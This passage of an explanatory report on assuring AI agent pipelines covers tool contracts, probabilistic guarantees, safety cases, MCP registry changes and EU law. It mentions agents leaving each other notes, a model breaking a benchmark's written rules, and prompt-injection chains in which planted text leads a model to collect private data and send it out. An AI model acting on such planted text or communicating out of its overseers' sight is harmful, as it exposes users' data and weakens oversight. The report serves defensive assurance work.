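The limits of such rules are clearer in the results on attacks, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Across recordings from 22 models, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 percent involved no harmful tool call, for example because the agent put the harmful content in its reply. The rest used values that were legitimate in themselves, so the program had nothing suspicious to detect.

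### ToolGuardian's test of combinations

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests a system that decides whether to admit a tool and, later, whether to allow particular calls in a given task. It compares three ways to make these decisions: explicit logic rules, conventional program code, and a language model with written instructions.

The admission test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, each adapted from a harmless tool and keeping its description. Evidence was added in four stages: the description, the tool's requests to the operating system, its effects in a mock environment, and its source code. After three stages, each of the three methods rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. With the source code, the logic rules caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. Source code can show that a tool can run commands or capture the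 screen, but many harmless tools need to do the same.

The second test had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. All three methods judged all 20 correctly. The researchers then removed the rules about combinations from the conventional code. It still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but wrongly allowed four of the eight with several steps. This is probably the most useful result, because it shows what a check of individual calls would have missed.

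The perfect score is much less informative. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules and that the set is small. Even if the eight longer scenarios had been a random sample of real work, eight correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 31 percent.

In one scenario, which closely resembles the company assistant, one tool reads records from a database and another updates a project on GitHub. The system allows both tools but blocks the sequence, because sensitive data could flow to an outside service. The abridged rules that were published block the update because of the order of the calls, whatever the update contains. The same rule would stop the assistant's leak, but it would also stop every harmless question an employee asks on the forum after looking up a record. Having employees approve the exact wording is less restrictive,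 but it takes their time.

### Why a model's guarantee is a rate

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracts for AI agents should state probabilities. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different plans. Testers would need statistical evidence even for a model that always gave the same output for the same input, because they can't try every input.

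Suppose three parts keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the pipeline is safe if all three do. The probability that it is safe is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of three parts has a 99 percent chance of keeping its guarantee, the chance that all three do is at least 97 percent, however their failures are related. That minimum falls to 90 percent for ten parts and to zero for a hundred. Engineers can calculate the exact figure by multiplying together the probability that the first part keeps its guarantee and the probability that each later part does, given that all the earlier ones have. They can get those probabilities only by testing the parts together.

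Bensalem and his colleagues note that models with shared weaknesses may fail at the same time. If all the parts must work, the simple bound is then too pessimistic, because simultaneous failures spoil fewer runs than separate ones. The opposite is true when one model checks another, because shared blind spots let more errors through. An integrator therefore has to know whether a second model adds another task or provides a backup.

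To be 95 percent confident that the assistant leaks data in less than 1 percent of sessions, testers need about 300 sessions without a leak. Three hundred steps within a few sessions are not a substitute, because each step depends on the text before it.

The rate also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the assistant leaks data in 0.1 percent of ordinary sessions, but in 20 percent of sessions where an angry customer's message is mixed in with the record. If 1 percent of test sessions include such a message, the overall rate is about 0.3 percent. If a billing failure raises that share to 30 percent, the overall rate rises to about 6 percent, although the model hasn't changed. The rate can be higher still under attack, because an attacker can choose the worst inputs every time.

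For numerical inputs, engineers can sometimes limit this problem with a contract under which a small departure from the assumption causes only a small loss of safety. This requires a way to measure the departure. The FDA can say that a glucose reading is 15 percent too high, but there is no agreed measure of how much two instructions differ in meaning. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning. Bensalem and his colleagues propose such tolerant contracts for AI agents but acknowledge that a suitable measure is missing.

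They also claim that safe agents need separate checks of the plan, the surroundings and the physical action. Their position paper uses a hypothetical care robot as its example, so it shows how the probabilities would combine but not whether the resulting figures would be high enough to be useful. Replacing the model would not change the wording of the contracts but would require measuring all the probabilities again.

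### What testers can still use

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on testing AI agents and related systems. They describe five mismatches between classical software testing and agents. Applied to the company assistant, fixing the list of parts helps with some of them:

| Mismatch | Classical assumption | Problem in the assistant | Does a fixed list of parts help? |
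|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same result | The same billing question can lead to different drafts and tool calls | Very little |
| Decomposition | Tests of parts and a limited set of connections support claims about the whole | The leak needs both tools and the model | Yes, because testers know every part, though not every sequence of calls |
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements exactly | "Explain the problem without revealing too much" has no exact test | No |
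| Environment | Testers can reproduce the conditions of use | Customers and forum users can write anything | No |
| Temporal | A result obtained before release stays valid | New records and stored memories change what the model reads | Partly, because the versions stay the same but the data does not |

Mirto and colleagues think classical methods still work within narrower limits. Testers can use component tests for parts that behave predictably, use contract tests where programs connect, and inject faults into tool responses and messages between agents. Engineers can apply failure-based hazard analysis to a particular tool call or handover, and control changes to models and tool descriptions as they do for other software. But according to the researchers, none of these methods alone can turn evidence about parts into a claim about a whole sequence of actions.

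Mission-level tests can supply some of that evidence, but only if testers judge the steps as well as the outcome. Xiao and colleagues examined recordings from a customer-service benchmark that scores only the final state of a database. An older model, Claude 3.7, succeeded in all four of its attempts at 25 to 60 percent of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it never got through all four attempts at a task without breaking at least one written rule. That overstates the problem, because nearly all its successful runs broke a fairly minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. But scoring only the final state could also miss a serious violation, such as a leak into a public forum, because the database could still be correct.

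The research is also uneven. Of the 262 papers, 105 are mainly about how agents behave and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. About two-thirds used simulated environments, and 21 percent used real ones. Only one reviewer screened the papers, and the study did not assess their quality, so the counts show where researchers have worked, not how well their methods perform. The small number of papers on whether evidence stays valid is a problem for anyone who wants to copy incremental acceptance, which depends on knowing when old evidence still applies.

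### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer reusable templates that separate claims, arguments and evidence. A small safety case for the assistant might contain:

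- Claim: the assistant almost never publishes customers' private data.
- Argument: text can reach the forum only through the gate, the gate rejects anything an employee has not approved, and employees rarely approve private data.
- Evidence: a review of the gate's code, attempts to get around it, and a trial in which employees check drafts that contain planted private data.

Separating the three makes gaps easier to find. For example, a review of the gate's code would not show how carefully employees read.

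Lee and colleagues explain why AI systems need different safety arguments from older machines. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and they may have no correct answers to compare its outputs with. A claim may then be comparative, for example that the assistant leaks no more often than staff who write posts themselves. But nobody may have checked whether the old way was safe enough. A supplier may also update its model without notice, in which case the pipeline is no longer fixed, even if the integrator's records show no change. Lee and colleagues include templates for model updates and for deciding how much risk to accept. They apply their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders, but one example can't show whether the templates make systems safer.

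Critics object more to how AI developers use safety cases than to the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly justify a finished model by showing that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers, by contrast, build a safety case throughout design, use and retirement, and rely on engineering decisions as well as tests. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. They also found a published example that gives evidence for a claim but no argument connecting the two.

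Their criticism is fair for a developer who can change how a model is trained, though they concede that the tests are often rigorous and that some proposals mention earlier stages of development. An integrator who buys a finished model has fewer choices but can still follow their main advice, to try removing a hazard before adding safeguards against it. For example, the database tool could give the model an error code and the date of the bill but leave out the customer's name and address, so employees would have much less private data to catch.

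Feakins and colleagues also doubt that mathematical proofs will work for general-purpose models. This fits the results on contracts, where the strongest guarantees concern the software around the model. A safety case for a fixed pipeline can combine proofs with measured rates, as long as it does not present a measured rate as a proof.

### Techniques with little or no evidence yet

Mechanism screening works for drugs because many dangerous pairs act on the same few enzymes. ToolGuardian's rules use a similar shortcut for data leaks. If analysts label each of fifty tools as a source of sensitive data, an outlet to the outside world, both or neither, they can use those labels to find the risky pairs among the 1,225 possible ones. The idea is promising, but Ravindran and Deochake tested it on only a few short sequences.

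It is much less clear whether screening would work for the ways models influence each other. A useful test would have to predict, from testing a model alone, how readily it will adopt another model's mistake or join a group that is breaking the rules. Reid and colleagues list six kinds of failure that could be a starting point, but their examples are hypothetical, and the list would still have to be turned into measurements that predict those failures.

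Surveillance could work better inside one company than it does for drugs. The integrator can log every session, including the harmless ones, so it knows how often each combination ran. Drug regulators seldom have such complete records. The total matters because twelve leaks in 10,000 sessions is a rate of 0.12 percent, while twelve in a million is a hundredth of that. The company also has to act on what it finds, which OpenAI failed to do when its staff noticed agents leaving each other notes.

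A public reporting scheme modelled on drug surveillance would be harder to make work. Each report would have to name the models, tools, versions and permissions involved, including those that seemed unrelated to the harm. To estimate a risk, analysts would also need to know how many sessions used the same combination without harm, and the companies that hold those figures may not want to share them. Omega compensates for missing exposure data on drugs by comparing shares of reports, but this requires many reports about other products and other harms.

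Frequent updates would leave even fewer reports for each version. Suppose companies report 48 incidents a year that involve a particular model and tool. If the model changes every month, analysts have an average of four reports per version. Combining the versions would give them more data, but could hide a fault that one update introduced and the next removed.

The closest existing duties are probably those for medical devices that contain AI. Mirto and colleagues report that European law requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale. In the United States, the FDA has finalized guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices, but its guidance on managing them over their whole life is still a draft. These rules apply to a product with a known maker and a stated medical use. A company that connects a general-purpose model to its own database may have no regulator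 to report to and no clear definition of an incident.

People also have to notice the harm and connect it to the pipeline. A customer may never see that their address is on a forum, and a stranger who sees it there cannot tell that an AI assistant posted it.

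## What changes when anyone can add a component

Suppose the company stops keeping a fixed list of tools and lets its assistant pick tools from a public catalog while it works. A customer writes in Portuguese about a bill, so the assistant finds a translation tool, connects to it and sends it the message. The pipeline is now an open composition, because strangers can add or change parts after the company has finished its assurance work.

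Assurance from evidence about parts relies on some or all of these premises:

- The integrator knows the parts.
- Their versions stay fixed.
- Their interfaces have a stated meaning.
- Faults in different parts are independent.
- No part is hostile.
- One integrator is responsible for the whole.

### Telephone features and household rules

Telephone companies faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, as they added features such as call waiting and call forwarding. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call reaches a busy line. Call forwarding can send that call to another number. If a customer has both, neither feature's specification covers which should apply. Engineers call such conflicts feature interactions. A phone company could settle this one by ranking the features, since it ran the exchange and knew which features each customer had.

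Ranking is harder when the features belong to different customers. Suppose Alice blocks calls from her phone to a premium-rate number, and Bob forwards his phone to that number. When Alice calls Bob, she reaches the number she blocked, although both features worked as specified.

Services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") let people without programming skills write rules that connect devices and websites. One rule might turn on the heater when the owner leaves work, and another might open the windows when the living room gets warm. Together they can open the windows of an empty house. The first rule triggers the second by heating the room, without any message passing between them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a 2017 finding by Mi, Qian and colleagues that more than half of IFTTT's services involved internet-connected devices, so there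 are many opportunities for physical interactions like this one.

### How two secure systems can leak when connected

Both examples involve rules that nobody had checked for safety. But the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that connecting systems can create security problems even if each one has passed a strict security test. He published the work in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

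The tests concern information flow, meaning what someone who sees only a system's public outputs can work out about its secret inputs. A system has nondeducibility if such an observer can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

In one example, two boxes, A and B, each receive secret messages and send a random number of secret dummy messages. A then stops and sends B a public signal to stop. Each box publicly reports whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. On its own, a box's report reveals nothing about the messages it received, because the dummies could have made the total either odd or even. Both boxes therefore have the property.

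Now connect them, so that each box's dummies go to the other, and let only A receive messages from outside:

| Messages counted | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Dummies sent by A | 3 | 3 |
| Dummies sent by B | 2 | 2 |
| Secret messages from outside | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 (even) | 5 (odd) |

Both boxes count every dummy, so their totals differ only by the number of outside messages. If the announcements differ, that number is odd, so the observer has learned something secret even though neither box has changed.

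McCullough proposed a stronger property called restrictiveness. His *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes how connecting restrictive systems produces a system that is also restrictive. Roughly, a secret input must not affect what the public sees afterwards, even if a public input follows immediately. Box B fails this requirement because a secret message that arrives just before the order to stop changes B's announcement, and B has no time to send another dummy to hide the effect.

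Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that a related property survives if there is no feedback between the systems. The example fits this result, because B's dummies would hide the total that A and B share if they went somewhere other than A. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a method for connecting systems safely when there is feedback.

AI pipelines have a lot of feedback, because the model reads each tool's result before it chooses the next call. Restrictiveness would also be very hard for a language model to satisfy, because a model that writes public text after reading a secret record would probably violate it.

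### Parts that nobody has listed

Many AI applications reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and anyone can publish a server in a public registry. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, which make about 234 million possible pairs. Kraishan could obtain source code for only two-thirds of the servers, and 2,548 pointed to code repositories no longer available.

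Tools also increasingly act on the world instead of just looking things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that directly change something outside the conversation rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool use.

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often two safe skills form a risky pair. They recorded which of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, each of 1,520 skills from one public catalog had, and listed ten combinations of capabilities that no agent should have. An agent that can both read files and send data, for instance, could leak private documents. Individually,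 651 skills contained none of the ten combinations, but 22 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills contained at least one.

Most of those warnings were false. The software assigned labels by searching for telltale phrases, and it often got the labels wrong. Wang and colleagues had two language models and a person review 200 of the warnings, and estimated that about 18 percent of all warnings were real. That suggests roughly 8,600 risky pairs, or 4 percent of all pairs. The person could see the models' verdicts and never overruled them when they agreed, so this check may have been less independent than it looks. Ten skills drawn at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, and on average about two of those would be risky.

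Reviewers who examine skills individually miss these pairs because, as *Runaway Reaction* (2026) points out, a pair allows sequences of actions that neither skill allows alone. A list of risky pairs would not be enough either. According to *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), two skills may be unconnected in one task and connected in another, depending on what the agent does with their outputs.

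Skills can give an agent the means to do harm, but an agent with a risky pair installed may still refuse to do it. Wang and colleagues asked six models directly to download and run an outside program, and varied only the installed skills. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair, so the skills did not make them more willing in this test.

### Versions that change without notice

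The registry keeps records of old versions, so Kraishan could compare what 8,900 servers had advertised over time. About 51 percent had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 41 percent had made at least one silent change, in which the server kept its identifiers but their meaning or destination changed. 370 servers moved to a different host without changing their names. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

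Many of the silent changes altered only descriptions. Even these can change what the pipeline does, because a model reads a tool's description to decide when and how to use it. The registry keeps no record of individual tools' definitions, so Kraishan could not measure how often they changed.

Skills change quickly too. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, followed 84,200 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 83 percent of changes came within a week of the previous one. They included only skills with more than three recorded changes, so a typical skill is probably more stable. Most of the skills they studied also stabilized after a few revisions.

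Under the FAA's procedure for shared avionics, any change to an application invalidates its acceptance letter. Of the servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they first appeared, so one of them could easily have changed before such a letter was finished.

### Descriptions in place of contracts

An integrator can't check whether one tool's guarantee satisfies another's assumption if neither tool's author has written them down. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools. All of them had a name, a description and an input format, but only 234 declared an output format. Just 7 percent of the descriptions contained any information about security.

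Even when a data format is declared, the meaning of the data can be unclear, as in the FDA's example of kilograms and pounds. If the list of components is fixed, the integrator can ask each supplier what its data means, but an assistant that connects to an unfamiliar tool mid-task has to guess from the tool's description.

Skills have similar gaps. Huang and colleagues found that 29 percent lacked a description of when an agent should use them, and only 35 percent included steps for checking the result.

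### Faults that many parts share

Tools by different authors may look independent but share code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects commonly used to build AI systems and found that they depend on 11,508 other packages. One faulty package can affect many projects at once. Enyedi describes how an attacker gained the trust of the maintainers of XZ Utils, a compression library, and hid a back door in it. Nearly 30,000 packages in two versions of the Linux operating system depended on that library.

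Authors also copy the same bad settings. The most common serious weakness in Kraishan's census was accepting connections without proper restrictions. The scanner found it in 9.6 percent of the servers whose code was available, or about 6.8 percent after correcting for false alarms. Most cases came from three recurring settings that popular templates make easy to use. If an integrator connects two servers as backups for each other, both may therefore have the same flaw.

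### Hostile parts and hostile text

Deliberately harmful components seem to be rare. *"Do Not Mention This to the User"* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, or about 0.16 percent. One group was behind more than half of the activity, and the catalogs removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Kraishan's scanner found no server with openly hostile instructions in its tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones.

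An agent that loaded 50 skills at random from that collection would have about an 8 percent chance of loading at least one of the 157. But agents do not choose at random, and attackers write descriptions that make their skills attractive, for example by imitating well-known brands. Ordinary defects are much more common than malice. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) cites audits that found serious security flaws in up to a quarter of published skills.

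An attacker may not need to add a component. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, assumed that every tool was secure by itself and that the attacker could only place text where some tool would read it, such as in a public post. That text could then cause the model to collect private data with one tool and send it out with another. Of the 12,230 tools they examined, 8.7 percent could serve as a link in such a chain, and 27 percent of the servers had at least one of these tools.

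### Why software safeguards transfer only in part

Software developers have dealt with untrusted parts for years. They sign packages, record exact versions in a list called a lockfile, and recompile programs to check that the published file matches its source code. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these safeguards do not transfer to AI systems, for four reasons:

- **Verifiability.** Two training runs with the same data and code produce different models, so nobody can check a model's origin by repeating the training. A digital fingerprint shows that a file has not changed, but not how someone produced it.
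- **Versioning.** Parts depend on each other in ways that no lockfile records. A prompt may work only because a certain model formats its answers in a certain way. If the model's provider updates it, customers may be unable to go back.
- **Observability.** Ordinary software often stops with an error when its parts don't match. An AI system usually keeps producing plausible answers of lower quality. If its search index, safety filter and instructions all changed in the same two weeks, its operators may not know which change to blame.
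- **Traceability.** A model can descend from several other models and datasets that belong to different organizations. Existing records of software origin can't represent this family tree.

Their account is convincing for models but too pessimistic for the rest of a pipeline. Most tools are ordinary programs, and an integrator who downloads one can still record its version and fingerprint. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that ordinary software is safe, either. In the SolarWinds attack, about 18,000 organizations downloaded a malicious update that carried the company's genuine signature.

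Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole AI system, which would list the model, prompts, data and tools that developers validated together. They concede that the lockfile would not bind a provider that runs the model on its own computers and can replace it at any time. The same problem arises with any tool that runs on its author's server.

### Who the integrator is under EU law

When an assistant picks its own tools, the integrator could be the company that built the assistant, the business that uses it, the maker of the model or the author of a tool. The European Union's AI Act partly resolves this by placing most duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

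The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Another company can become the provider of such a system by putting its own name on it, modifying it substantially, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A change counts as substantial if the original provider's assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider can therefore plan for new tools in its assessment, but it has to do so without knowing what those tools will be.

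The provider must also have written agreements with suppliers of tools and components, so that it gets the information it needs. But the Act exempts suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source license, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Many tools in a public catalog would fall under this exemption, so the provider would be responsible for parts whose suppliers don't have to give it any information.

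Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to tools involves no training, so it would not trigger these duties.

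A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as machinery. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). An assistant that answers billing questions would probably not be high-risk, so these duties would not identify an integrator for it, although data protection law would still apply to the company.

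### Restricting the catalog

One response is to let agents use only components that someone has reviewed, as in the human-certified module repositories Enyedi proposes. A module would pass automated checks of its origin and dependencies, a human security review, and a trial run in an isolated environment. It would then receive an assurance level and a machine-readable description of its interface. Several people would have to approve changes, so an attacker could not succeed by winning over a single maintainer.

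This would restore several of the premises at once, but it would reduce openness the most. If each review took two working days, reviewing every server in the MCP registry would take almost 200 person-years. Reviewing less than a year's worth of updates, at half a day each, would take another 84 person-years. A certified repository would therefore have to be much smaller than the registry or grow very slowly.

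Enyedi reports no trial of the proposal. The closest precedent is a Microsoft library of reviewed modules for setting up cloud services, which shows that a company can maintain such a collection for a narrow purpose. Reviewers could still approve two skills that are risky together, and Enyedi lists contracts for safe combinations as an unsolved problem.

### Checking certificates at the moment of connection

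Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for machines that first connect to each other while in use. Engineers analyze each machine in advance and write a certificate that lists its safety guarantees and the conditions under which each one holds. The machines compare certificates when they connect.

For example, a hay baler might be allowed to control a tractor's speed only if the tractor guarantees a response time and the baler guarantees that its speed commands stay within a safe range. If either guarantee is missing, the driver keeps control. The conditions can include live evidence, such as whether a sensor is working. A driverless hauler could go through the same kind of check before joining a quarry's fleet.

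Anyone could still build a part, but it would need a certificate written in a shared vocabulary and issued by someone the other builders trust. Researchers have demonstrated such certificates, called ConSerts, on farm machinery, where the guarantees concern measurable things such as speed and response time. Writing one for a language model would be much harder, because the guarantee would be a rate that holds only for inputs like those in the model's tests. A certificate also can't prevent harm from an interaction that the people who wrote it did not foresee.

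### Limiting what any assembly may do

An integrator can also set rules that apply to the whole pipeline, whatever parts it contains. The gate in front of the company's posting tool works this way if every tool that can send data outside has to go through it. The company then doesn't need to know who wrote a new tool or how it works.

That condition is easy to get wrong. If the translation tool runs on a stranger's server, the assistant sends private data outside the company by using it, even though the tool seems only to return text. The company would have to treat every remote tool as a way for private data to leave.

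Of the four responses, this one has the most direct evidence for AI pipelines. Besides ToolGuardian's small trial, Wang and colleagues built a program that checks for forbidden combinations whenever a user installs a skill. The check takes less than a thousandth of a second, but blocking every pair it flags would block about five and a half pairs for each one that is really risky. It also relies on what a skill's files reveal, so a hostile author could hide a capability from it. Isolating each tool and blocking its access to files and networks is safer, because the limits hold even if the author lied. But users lose some useful combinations, such as a tool that reads local documents and one that searches the web.

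### Checking again after each change

Kraishan recommends that a user's software record a server's address and the fingerprints of its packages at first use, then alert the user if either changes. The registry would also record versions of tool definitions, and a move to a new host would require fresh consent. People could still publish whatever they liked, but updates, including those that fix security flaws, would no longer reach users automatically.

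Users might also stop reading the alerts. Kraishan counted 16,627 changes made in less than a year to the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. At that rate, someone with twenty such servers would see about 37 changes, though a few very active servers raise the average.

Kraishan measured how often servers change but did not test whether alerts would prevent harm. Repeating a security scan after each change may not help much. Huang and colleagues examined 876 changes that developers made to make skills more secure. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15 percent of these changes and more after 13 percent. Another reported fewer after 11 percent and more after 7 percent. Either most of the changes achieved little or the scanners could not detect the improvement.

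A remote tool may change without triggering any check, because its owner can replace the software behind the same address and leave the published version number unchanged.
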